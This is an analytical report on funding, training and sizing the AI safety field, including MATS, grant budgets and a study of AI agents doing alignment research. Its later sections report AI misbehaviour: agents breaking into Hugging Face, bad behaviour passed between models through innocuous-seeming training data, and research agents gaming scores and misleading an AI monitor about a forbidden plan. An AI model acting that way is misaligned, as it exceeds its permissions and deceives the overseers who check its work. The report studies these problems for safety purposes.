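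Restraint may also benefit a company. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in the same practices. If so, a delay could help Anthropic recruit and put some pressure on its rivals to match it. But he offers no figures, and recruits have a reason to tell a new employer what it wants to hear.

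Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected that the largest companies would write any rules for frontier labs and then keep everyone else out. He added that Amodei had said a great deal about controlling AI but nothing about controlling the officials who could switch it off. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would be exempt, but a new lab would face the cost of audits and paperwork just as it became a serious competitor. The waiting period would be the greatest burden for whichever company had just trained the strongest model, which in late 2026 was probably Anthropic.

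## Paying for AI safety research

A frontier lab that moves compute to safety also decides what its safety researchers study and publish. Safety researchers at universities and non-profits depend on donors and governments, whose spending has grown quickly. The foundation Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In September 2026 it expected to commit more than $1 billion that year. Fieldbuilding includes training programmes and events, so only part of this money pays for research.

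### Commitments, pledges and cash

The fullest list of funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), from a platform where donors and applicants post grants in public. Its figures for 13 funders add up to about $570 million in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Both sums count some money twice, because funders also give to one another. They also mix money at very different stages:

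| Source of money | Latest figure | Stage | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million in 2025; over $1 billion expected in 2026 | Committed | Technical safety, security and fieldbuilding |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $34 million in 2025; $63 million in the main 2026 round | Recommended to its donors | Mostly reducing extinction risk from AI, including campaigns to restrict it |
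| UK Alignment Project | Over £27 million | First 60 grants awarded | Research on making AI act as people intend |
| US AI Forge | About $1.5 million per award | Applications open in November 2026 | University research on understanding and controlling AI |
| OpenAI Foundation | Over $130 million | Being finalised in June 2026; no list by November | AI "resilience", including biosecurity, cybersecurity and effects on young people |
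| Anthropic's founders | $112 billion | Pledged | Charity of any kind |
| Anthropic's staff, with company matching | About $76 billion | Pledged | Charities that the staff choose |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Shares set aside | Public benefit of any kind |

Even after a funder commits money, it can take years to reach researchers. Coefficient Giving's 2026 total includes more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a safety non-profit. The OpenAI Foundation had approved over $750 million in agreements across all its programmes by late September but had paid out only about $200 million, according to a press report that Manifund cites.

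The UK government's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, and companies and other governments supply part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026). The Canadian institute that supported Geoffrey Hinton's neural-network group also backs the project. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reports that a typical project receives £50,000 to £1 million, and that OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects get funded.

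### How this compares with capability spending

Companies that build generative AI raised $217.7 billion in the first half of 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). That is more than 100 times what Manifund's 13 funders expect to give in the whole year. The comparison is unfair, though, because investors' money also pays for sales staff and for the chips that serve customers, and a company may spend it over several years.

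Research spending in a single year is a closer comparison. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, about 30 times what Coefficient Giving committed to safety that year. Some of that compute went to safety research, but the true gap was probably wider because the estimate leaves out OpenAI's salaries and all spending by other labs. If OpenAI had shifted 5 per cent of that $5 billion to safety, the $250 million would have exceeded Coefficient Giving's whole safety budget.

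Anthropic's IPO could narrow the gap. Its seven founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). Giving 1 per cent of that to safety research would match Coefficient Giving's expected commitments for 2026. But many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. UA.News' *Anthropic IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* divides the rest of the promised money into about $23 billion from staff, $53 billion in company matching and an $80 billion fund.

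None of the $80 billion is reserved for safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that the company keeps its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value, and mentions help for workers as one possible use of the fund. Before announcing the fund, the company had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on workers.

### What happened when FTX collapsed

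Safety groups have lost a rich donor before. In February 2022, Sam Bankman-Fried and a few colleagues at the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, which planned to give away at least $100 million that year and possibly $1 billion. Its main subjects included AI safety and preventing pandemics. By the end of June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million.

On 10 November 2022, the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its promises. Some recipients had already hired people or left jobs. Those who had received the money risked having to return it, because a bankrupt company's administrators can try to recover gifts it made before it failed. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several effective altruist projects, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything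 it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, a safety non-profit, chose to return its $1.25 million grant.

Open Philanthropy, the largest remaining funder, invited the affected groups to apply for replacement money, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund offered fast grants. But just as more people needed its help, Open Philanthropy paused most of its new commitments on long-term risks while it worked out how much more selective it had to be. Nobody seems to have added up how much of the lost money other donors replaced.

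The field still depends heavily on one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, who supply most of Coefficient Giving's money. Moskovitz also provided $29 million of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's $63 million main round in 2026, and Jaan Tallinn provided the rest. Coefficient Giving accounts for about 72 per cent of Manifund's total for 2025. If it had stopped giving and others had replaced a quarter of its money, the field would have lost about 54 per cent of its funding. The couple's fortune is more secure than Bankman-Fried's was. Forbes India's *Change agents* put Moskovitz's wealth at $11 billion, with about another $10 billion in the couple's foundation. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that other donors supplied more than $200 million in 2025 across all its causes.

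The newer donors share a different weakness, since much of their wealth depends on AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked how likely the leading labs were to lose 80 per cent of their value within two years. One person he consulted reported that Claude put the chance at 10 per cent and thought it might be higher. Such a fall would still leave the Anthropic founders' pledge worth $22 billion, so money for safety would not run out. But groups that had expanded because they expected more money would be in danger, as happened with FTX.

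Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI labs is coming to depend on the labs' own share prices. Redwood Research, for example, helped investigate the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, and its main funder expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. A slowdown in AI development that hurt AI companies' shares could therefore shrink the budget for the research meant to make use of the delay. Some funders try to stay independent. The Astralis Foundation takes no money from major AI companies or their employees, and Coefficient Giving donates its stakes in AI companies to a malaria charity.

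### More money than people to spend it

Coefficient Giving's staff say they have enough money but too few people to choose grants. *ai safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, estimates that a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that the money would otherwise usually sit in an account for another year.

Scott Alexander was not convinced, and in a comment he named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away millions on the advice of part-time recommenders. The reply was that some good groups want other donors so that they don't rely on one, some could use more money but not well enough to justify it, and others were waiting for a review. Finding a founder for a project that nobody has proposed also takes far more staff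 time than judging an application. Both sides may be right, because it is easier to enlarge a group that already works well than to create a new one.

Funders of AI safety research have plenty of applicants. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that he struggled to find worthy applications when he advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, but that by 2025 there were more good ones than the fund could support. In 2026 a new programme, grantmaking.ai, received 581 applications and funded 33, at an average of about $30,000 each. Larger grants have paid for existing groups to grow. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* describes one non-profit's plan to expand its research team with money committed in 2025.

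These examples suggest that funding has increased the amount of safety research, but by less than the funding itself has grown. Part of any rapid increase in funding goes into higher pay, as Goolsbee found with American government research.

### The price of a new subject

A field can grow faster than it trains students only by attracting scientists who already work on something else. These scientists have good reasons to refuse, because changing subject means losing some of the value of their knowledge, reputation and contacts, and they may publish little for a year or two. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill and colleagues, 2025) analysed millions of papers and found that the further researchers moved from their previous work, the less impact the new work tended to have.

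*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimated how much money it takes to overcome this reluctance. The economist Kyle Myers studied competitions in which NIH set aside money for particular topics, unlike its ordinary grants, for which scientists propose their own. He compared the text of each call for applications with scientists' earlier publications to measure how much they would have to change their research, then looked at who applied.

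Scientists are more likely to apply if the topic is close to their own work or if more money is available. Comparing the two effects gives a price for changing direction. In simplified form, suppose a scientist's interest in a competition is:

a × similarity + b × expected funding

If the topic becomes one unit less similar, expected funding must rise by a/b to keep the scientist equally interested. Expected funding is the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it, so a one-in-five chance of winning $1 million counts as $200,000.

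Myers found that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get scientists to change the direction of their research even slightly. However, targeted funding competitions also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

Myers's result may not carry over to AI. A biologist who changes subject may need new equipment and animals, while a computer scientist can often keep using the same tools. But Myers measured fairly small moves within medical research, and a pure mathematician who takes up AI safety moves much further. The value of staying in one's field also changes over time. Engineers and physicists moved quickly into neural networks after 1986, when the field was exciting and had a new method to try. Scott Alexander's *Open Thread 451* (2026) advertises a similar opportunity for mathematicians discouraged by AI's progress in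 their field. The prizewinning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is founding the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which hopes to employ 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and 30 to 100 by that September.

### A budget for 100 researchers

Suppose a funder wants 100 experienced researchers to move into AI safety for three years. The following estimate assumes that:

- each person earns $160,000 a year, which is what Schmidt Sciences, a science foundation, offers its AI fellows
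- benefits, offices and administration add 40 per cent, or $64,000
- each person uses $50,000 of compute a year
- one in five recruits leaves after the first year, so the funder must start with 125
- ten experienced safety researchers supervise them, at $400,000 a year each including overheads

Each recruit therefore costs $274,000 a year.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| First year, 125 recruits | 125 × $274,000 | $34.3 million |
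| Second and third years, 100 recruits | 100 × 2 × $274,000 | $54.8 million |
| Supervisors | 10 × 3 × $400,000 | $12.0 million |
| Total | | $101.1 million |

That is about $1 million for each person who stays. If newcomers produce nothing useful in their first six months, and the work of those who leave is not counted, the funder gets 250 years of research at about $404,000 each. If 30 of the 100 who stay would have moved into AI safety without the programme, each additional researcher costs $1.44 million.

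The total is about a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026, so cost alone would not prevent such a programme, but a shortage of supervisors might. The ten people needed to guide newcomers would otherwise be doing safety research themselves, and the budget pays their salaries but does not replace that research. A larger programme would also have to recruit people who were less interested to begin with, so the second 100 researchers would probably cost more than the first.

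### Grants, prizes, fellowships and free compute

A grant pays for effort, whether or not the research succeeds. Grants suit questions that nobody knows how to answer, but the funder has to judge in advance who is likely to make progress. A prize pays only for success, so the funder needs to recognise a good result but not predict who will produce it. Researchers must find other funding until they win, which favours people who already have salaries.

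A prize works best when others can check whether the goal has been met. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering $5 million to $20 million for starting inspections between frontier labs, which would be much easier to verify than "better understanding of AI". Funders can also reward finished work. By autumn 2026, the Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down, had given $132,000 in grants to eight applicants and $75,000 in prizes for existing work. Such prizes cannot change the work they reward, but they may encourage other people to try something similar.

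Fellowships pay for a person's time, and often for training, without specifying a result in advance. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, offers $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to move into AI safety or biosecurity full-time, and decides in 12 days on average. The value of these grants depends on how many recipients stay in the field.

Free compute lets researchers run experiments but doesn't cover their salaries. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for its own training service, to study models that anyone can download. This could be what a university group with salaries but few chips needs, but it is much less useful than the same amount in cash to someone without a salary. Nvidia has promised British safety researchers compute that it values at $250 million over five years, far more than the whole Alignment Project,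 though the gift probably costs Nvidia less than that.

### When safety research also improves AI

A successful safety method can make AI more useful and so attract money for capability research. Critics often cite reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop in 2017 to teach AI systems goals that are hard to write down as rules.

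In RLHF, people compare two answers from an AI system and choose the better one. A second model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts these choices:

chance that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores one point more than answer B, people should prefer A about 73 per cent of the time. Developers then train the system to produce answers that score highly.

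In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from a model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to answers from GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large. OpenAI used the same approach for ChatGPT, whose success started a rush of investment in AI. RLHF is an incomplete safety method because it rewards answers that people like, and people sometimes like flattery or confident mistakes.

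Paul Christiano, who helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), defended that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that the method was so simple that companies would soon have adopted something like it anyway, so the safety researchers had little effect on the pace of AI. He also argued that safety researchers needed a basic method that worked before they could study its failures and develop better ones.

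The first reply is plausible, because companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions. But if it is right, safety researchers also deserve less credit, because the safety benefits would have arrived soon anyway. The second reply is stronger when applied to research that still needs doing than to the decision to build RLHF into a popular product. Safety researchers could have studied RLHF's weaknesses without ChatGPT, though probably with less money and fewer examples.

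Funders can reduce the problem by choosing topics that help safety more than capability. For instance, testing whether a model hides its intentions does less to improve a product than teaching the model to follow instructions. Thinking Machines Lab applies the same idea to computer security by inviting research on skills that help defenders fix weaknesses more than they help attackers exploit them. The distinction is never perfect, because a lab that can detect more faults may feel safe enough to release its next model sooner.

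### New research or a new label?

When funding for AI safety grows quickly, researchers have a reason to describe their existing work as safety research. For example, a robotics group might relabel a reliability project as safety research and continue the same work. The funder would then spend more on safety without increasing the amount of safety research.

A funder could start by comparing each applicant's proposal with their earlier papers, as Myers did. Little change in subject might mean that the researcher has only relabeled their usual work as safety research, or that they already worked on safety. To find out what difference the grant made, the funder needs to know what the researcher would have done without it.

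A funder can reasonably estimate the effect of a grant by comparing winners with applicants who only just missed out. Suppose safety makes up 10 per cent of both groups' research before the competition, and three years later it makes up 70 per cent for the winners and 40 per cent for the others. The grant then accounts for about 30 percentage points of the winners' increase, and the other 30 would probably have happened anyway. Reviewers for grantmaking.ai endorsed 91 applications but the programme funded only 33 projects, so at least 58 endorsed applicants could be used for comparison. The funder would need to ask them about their work later, or count their publications.

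Judging whether the work improved safety is harder. *Safetywashing* (Ren and colleagues, 2024) found that AI models' scores on several popular safety tests correlated strongly with their scores on general capability tests, so a group could appear to make progress on safety merely by using a more capable model. A funder can guard against this by asking researchers to show an improvement between versions of a model with the same general capability.

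## Training AI safety researchers

Marius Hobbhahn took about eight years to go from first taking an interest in AI safety to working on it full-time. In his first week at university in 2015, someone handed him *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's book on the dangers of advanced AI. He studied cognitive science and computer science, began a doctorate in machine learning, and in 2022 started safety research on the side with a grant. Early the next year he paused the doctorate to join MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley, California. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. In *Apply to MATS Summer 2026*, an advertisement for the programme, he says Apollo would almost certainly not exist without MATS.

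*The case for AI safety capacity building work*, by Asya Bergal, draws on a 2023 survey by her team at Coefficient Giving, which funds MATS and many similar programmes. The team asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, what had most influenced their careers. Sixty per cent put something the team funded among their top four influences. A quarter named a university group and a fifth named 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, but only 2 per cent named MATS, which was then still small. The survey left out people who had tried the field and given up, so it probably overstates the programmes' influence. But it suggests that most people are already interested in AI safety before they apply for research training.

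### From a course to a fellowship

BlueDot Impact's introductory course is a common first step. MATS is a later step, for people who can already do some research. It pairs each fellow with an experienced mentor. The Anthropic Fellows programme is similar, but its mentors all work for Anthropic.

| | BlueDot course | MATS | Anthropic Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 450 (2022) | About 2,200 (summer 2026) | – |
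| Places | 342 offers | About 120 offers, 108 accepted | 10 to 15 in the pilot |
| Length | Part-time | About three months, sometimes extended by six or more | Four months, after a six-month pilot |
| Cost per person | £440 | $43,200 for stipend and compute, plus housing, food and travel | About $125,000 for stipend and compute |
| Research | Mainly teaching | More than 215 publications in four years | Papers from over 80% of one early cohort |
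| Alumni | Nearly 1,000 of 7,000 in full-time safety jobs | 75% in AI alignment, transparency and security | Over 35% joined Anthropic |

The MATS figure is the amount the program offers fellows who start in January 2027. The Anthropic figure assumes 17 weeks at $3,850 a week, the rate listed in the University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*, plus about $15,000 a month for compute. Neither figure includes staff or mentors' time, so the full cost is higher.

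MATS accepted a third of its applicants in 2022 and about 5 per cent in 2026. MATS's *Stream–applicant matching* describes how it selected applicants in summer 2026. MATS used a language model to reject people who clearly fell below a minimum standard, then narrowed the field further using AI-graded scores. The 1,059 who reached the last stage applied to particular mentors, who ranked them. Of the 108 who accepted places, 40 got their first choice.

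The fellowships have produced some well-known research. In one Anthropic Fellows project, an AI model with a preference for owls generated sequences of numbers, and a second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. Anthropic reports that bad behaviour can spread the same way, even after strict filtering of the data, but only between models built from the same base model. A developer could therefore pass a fault from one model to another through training data that looks harmless.

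### Who counts the alumni

The programmes mostly collect the data on their own results. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 people, or 46 per cent, replied, according to Richards, who reported the results for MATS. Of these, 78 per cent worked on alignment, including 29 per cent who worked independently, and one person worked on capabilities. The share among all the alumni surveyed could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others worked on alignment, to 90 per cent, if all of them did. People who had left the field may have been less likely to reply.

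The newest figure, 75 per cent of alumni from before 2026, covers far more people. But MATS does not explain on its application page how it counts alumni it has lost touch with.

MATS also surveyed alumni in the third quarter of 2025, and 123 replied. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni are probably overrepresented. It counted blank answers about publications or funding as "no", which lowers the reported rates of both, but this cannot correct for people who never opened the survey. When asked how the programme had helped, 32 people mentioned better research skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional contacts and 21 a mentor's reference. A stronger CV may get a trainee a job that an equally good applicant would otherwise have taken, in which case the trainee benefits but the field gains no additional researcher. Better skills are more likely to increase the amount of useful research.

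### How big is the field?

The most detailed count of people working on AI safety is Stephen McAleese's from September 2025, one of the sources for 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*. He listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated each one's full-time staff from its website. His total was about 600 people in technical research and 500 in policy, campaigning and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The number of technical staff had grown by about 21 per cent a year, and at that rate would have reached about 750 by the autumn of 2026.

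McAleese counted jobs at organisations he recognised as safety groups. This leaves out many academics and much of China's safety research, and a member of one university group told him that his count for the group was far too low. Some non-technical totals are probably too high, because the organisations also study unrelated questions. His figures for frontier labs are now badly out of date. He put Anthropic's technical safety staff at 40, but the company reassigned more people than that to safety and security in November 2026.

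Research papers suggest much faster growth. Leading machine-learning conferences accepted 48 safety papers in 2022 and 370 in 2024, according to an AI classifier. Staff at the organisations on McAleese's list can hardly have become that much more productive, so many of the papers must come from people he did not count, or from researchers who had started to call their work safety research. The number of people who spend most of their time on technical safety could easily be twice his figure, though that is a guess.

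### Too few people to lead

Both applicants and money are plentiful. Donors gave about $9 million to AI safety in 2017, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, and one funder alone expects to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. A shortage of compute holds back some projects, but $24,000 is enough for many experiments on small models.

Mentors look plentiful too. For the winter of 2024–25, 87 researchers offered to mentor a total of 223 people, while MATS expected to have 80 places (*MATS mentor selection* explains how it chose among the mentors). MATS grew from 31 fellows and seven mentors in 2022 to about 120 fellows and 100 mentors in the summer of 2026. But it accepted only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for the winter of 2026, so mentors who meet its standards are harder to find than willing ones. Supervising someone for a summer is also a much smaller commitment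 than employing them for years.

AI safety fellowships appear to train more researchers than there are new posts for. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that about 2,000 people will train as AI safety research fellows in 2026. If the organisations on McAleese's list grew by 21 per cent, they would add only about 130 technical posts in a year. Even if the real number, including labs and universities, were five times that, there would be about three new fellows for every new post. The actual competition is somewhat milder, because some fellowships are part-time and about a fifth of fellows do more than one.

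Employers say they cannot find the right people. 80,000 Hours reports that some safety jobs attract hundreds of applicants, but only a small fraction have the required skills, and those few tend to get several offers. The field has many people at the start of their careers and few experienced managers, so senior researchers end up managing whether or not they are good at it. One policy fellowship drew thousands of applications, but its organisers heard from only a few qualified people for a job helping to run it.

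The shortage is therefore of people who can choose a research direction and run a team. A ten-week programme cannot produce many of them directly, though a few alumni, such as Hobbhahn, reach that level quickly. Bergal thinks many of the people safety organisations are now hiring for technical or policy work could found or help lead a training organisation, and would achieve more that way. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* announced a track for founders and people who build up the field, and a move to three cohorts a year. The track addresses the shortage of leaders, but the extra cohorts will increase competition for junior posts.

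### What 100 trainees add

A programme that places 75 of its 100 trainees in safety work has not created 75 safety researchers. Some would have got there without it, and some trainees go into capability research. The cost of each additional safety researcher is:

N × c ÷ (S − A − k × D)

N is the number of trainees and c is the cost of training each one. S is the number who end up in safety work, A is the number of those who would have done so anyway, and D is the number the programme leads into capability research. The last input, k, is the number of safety researchers needed to offset one extra capability researcher.

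Of the inputs below, the figure of 75 comes from MATS. The others are invented: $70,000 per trainee, 40 trainees who would have entered the field anyway, five who go into capability research because of the programme, and k equal to 1.

| Who counts | People | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who was trained | 100 | $70,000 |
| Those who work on safety afterwards | 75 | $93,000 |
| Without the 40 who would have done so anyway | 35 | $200,000 |
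| After subtracting five for capability research | 30 | $233,000 |

These costs do not include anyone's salary after the training. If 65 people would have entered the field anyway instead of 40, the programme would add only five researchers, at $1.4 million each. The result also depends heavily on k. At k = 3 the cost is $350,000, and at k = 7 the programme does no good overall.

Ryan Kidd of MATS has argued that many of the people it rejects are proficient but have no better option. He thinks that without such programmes, junior researchers would apply for grants, move to a research centre and hope that a mentor answered their emails. That suggests A is fairly low, but Kidd helps run the programme. MATS could check by finding out what became of the people it narrowly rejected. More than 900 of those who reached the last stage in the summer of 2026 got no offer, and the mentors had already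 ranked many of them.

By the same calculation, an introductory course can look cheap. 80,000 Hours assumes that BlueDot deserves credit for roughly 100 careers, about a tenth of its nearly 1,000 alumni now in safety jobs. If each of its 7,000 students cost £440, as in 2022, that comes to about £31,000 per career. But a student may take the course, join a university group and then go to MATS. If each programme claims a share of the credit for that student without subtracting the others' shares, their combined total can exceed the actual number of researchers.

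### When the job is at a frontier lab

Anthropic reports that over 35 per cent of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety. The company considers this a success, but to people who think Anthropic is making AI more dangerous, the fellowship looks more like a way to recruit staff than a contribution to safety.

The best argument for safety research jobs at AI labs is that they give researchers access to unreleased models. Labs also decide how to train the systems that people use, so a method developed inside a lab is more likely to be adopted.

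Critics reply that safety work at a lab can help it build better products, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did, and that a respected safety team makes the company more attractive to recruits, customers and politicians. The boundary between safety work and product development may also be getting less clear. *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, 2026) describes projects in safety, security and machine learning, while the fellowship's pilot was for safety research alone. The stipend is roughly three times what MATS paid in the autumn of 2026, which makes it harder for independent groups to compete for the same people.

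Direct moves into capability research seem rare. A quick estimate in 2025 found that around 30 (4.5 per cent) of about 650 alumni of nine fellowships, including MATS, worked at frontier labs outside the safety teams. But alumni figures cannot settle the wider dispute, because a safety job at a lab is counted as a success whatever its effect on the lab.

Defenders of training also point out that safety is the smaller field. Suppose there are 10,000 capability researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and a programme adds 500 to each. The ratio of capability to safety researchers falls from ten to one to seven to one, but the pace of AI does not depend on that ratio. If 1 per cent more researchers speeds up progress by 0.5 per cent, the extra 500 capability researchers would bring a milestone 18 months away forward by about two weeks. Whether 50 per cent more safety researchers would be worth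 losing those two weeks depends on how productive they are. If the 4.5 per cent estimate is even roughly right, the trade looks favourable.

The case for a safety researcher taking a job at an AI lab is good when the research needs an unreleased model. It is weaker when the researcher could do the same work elsewhere on a model anyone can download, or when the lab could easily have hired someone nearly as good.

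### AI agents as safety researchers

One Anthropic fellow has tested whether AI can do some of the work that fellows train for. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying harmful requests hidden in trick prompts.

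For each behaviour, some agents first surveyed the published research. Five others, all running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, described it in a short paper and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. The agent then trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result on three to five tests. The five agents could see and build on one another's results, but they were not allowed to copy answers from a stronger model or train on the tests.

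The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) ÷ (perfect score − old score)

A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 would score 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which penalizes a method that works on only some of the tests. Scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.05 have an ordinary average of 0.35 but a geometric mean of 0.23. Any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions was disqualified.

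For all ten behaviours, the top-ranked method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues selected for further trials worked on models up to 4.7 times as large and nearly always helped in longer simulated conversations.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety contributed 30 ideas for seven of the behaviours, with up to eight hours for each idea. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after searching for an average of 6.4 hours. At the quoted rates of $4 an hour for an agent and $150 for a person, five agents working for 6.4 hours cost $128, excluding chips, while eight hours of a researcher's time cost $1,200.

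Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods for each behaviour and kept the best. With that many attempts, some of the winning margin is probably luck. A better test would let people run experiments and revise their ideas too.

Chen and colleagues also started 30 new runs from the human ideas. More worryingly for human researchers, 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction did about as well. But the agents still relied on earlier human research. 98 per cent of their methods in the work on agreeing with false beliefs built on one published approach. When the researchers removed the literature survey in a single trial, the score fell from 29.4 to 20.7 per cent.

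The last experiment needed a lab's private models. Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve a version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 from before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 raised that version's score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released. The score covers only the ten behaviours, so the result does not mean that Sonnet 5 reproduced nearly all of Anthropic's alignment work.

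Chen and colleagues list other limits. Their tests are a proxy for how a model behaves in real use, and they did not check whether the improvements survive a lot of further training. The methods may have harmed abilities the team didn't measure, and the strongest human researchers might have done better. Their monitor also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these involved resubmitting the same model in the hope of a lucky score, but eight involved trying to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan.

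### Fewer researchers or more supervisors?

The agents did well on a task with a clear score. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out that much of alignment research has no such score. Someone has to judge whether good test results mean that a more capable model is safe, and researchers can't safely find out by releasing a dangerous model. Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, fear that AI agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if none of the agents intended to deceive anyone.

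Training rewards agents for work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones people miss. Agents also make mistakes that a human reviewer might not think to look for. For example, an agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

AI agents that design safety tests may make related mistakes. Suppose a dangerous model has a one in ten chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests are independent, it has a one in 100,000 chance of passing them all. If one agent designed all five and gave them the same flaw, the chance could be as high as one in ten. More AI-generated evidence would then make people more confident without making them much safer.

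This changes which people are worth training. MATS has mostly placed people who improve existing ideas through experiments, much as the agents did. Demand for people with only that skill could fall quickly. The field has more need for people who can invent a test for a new kind of failure, notice when a result is too good to be true, or judge whether several pieces of evidence share a weakness.

One commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity building work*, who expects AI to surpass the best human experts in 2028, would already put less effort into the earliest stages of training. Another replied that newcomers with AI tools don't need five years of experience to be useful. The first view is reasonable if AI improves that fast. If it doesn't, cutting junior training would eventually leave fewer supervisors, since people usually learn to judge research by doing some.

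Supervising AI agents already takes more time than people have. One person would need about 40 working weeks to spend an hour checking each of the 1,601 methods that Chen and colleagues' agents proposed. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.8, the model that proposed the methods, do most of the checking.
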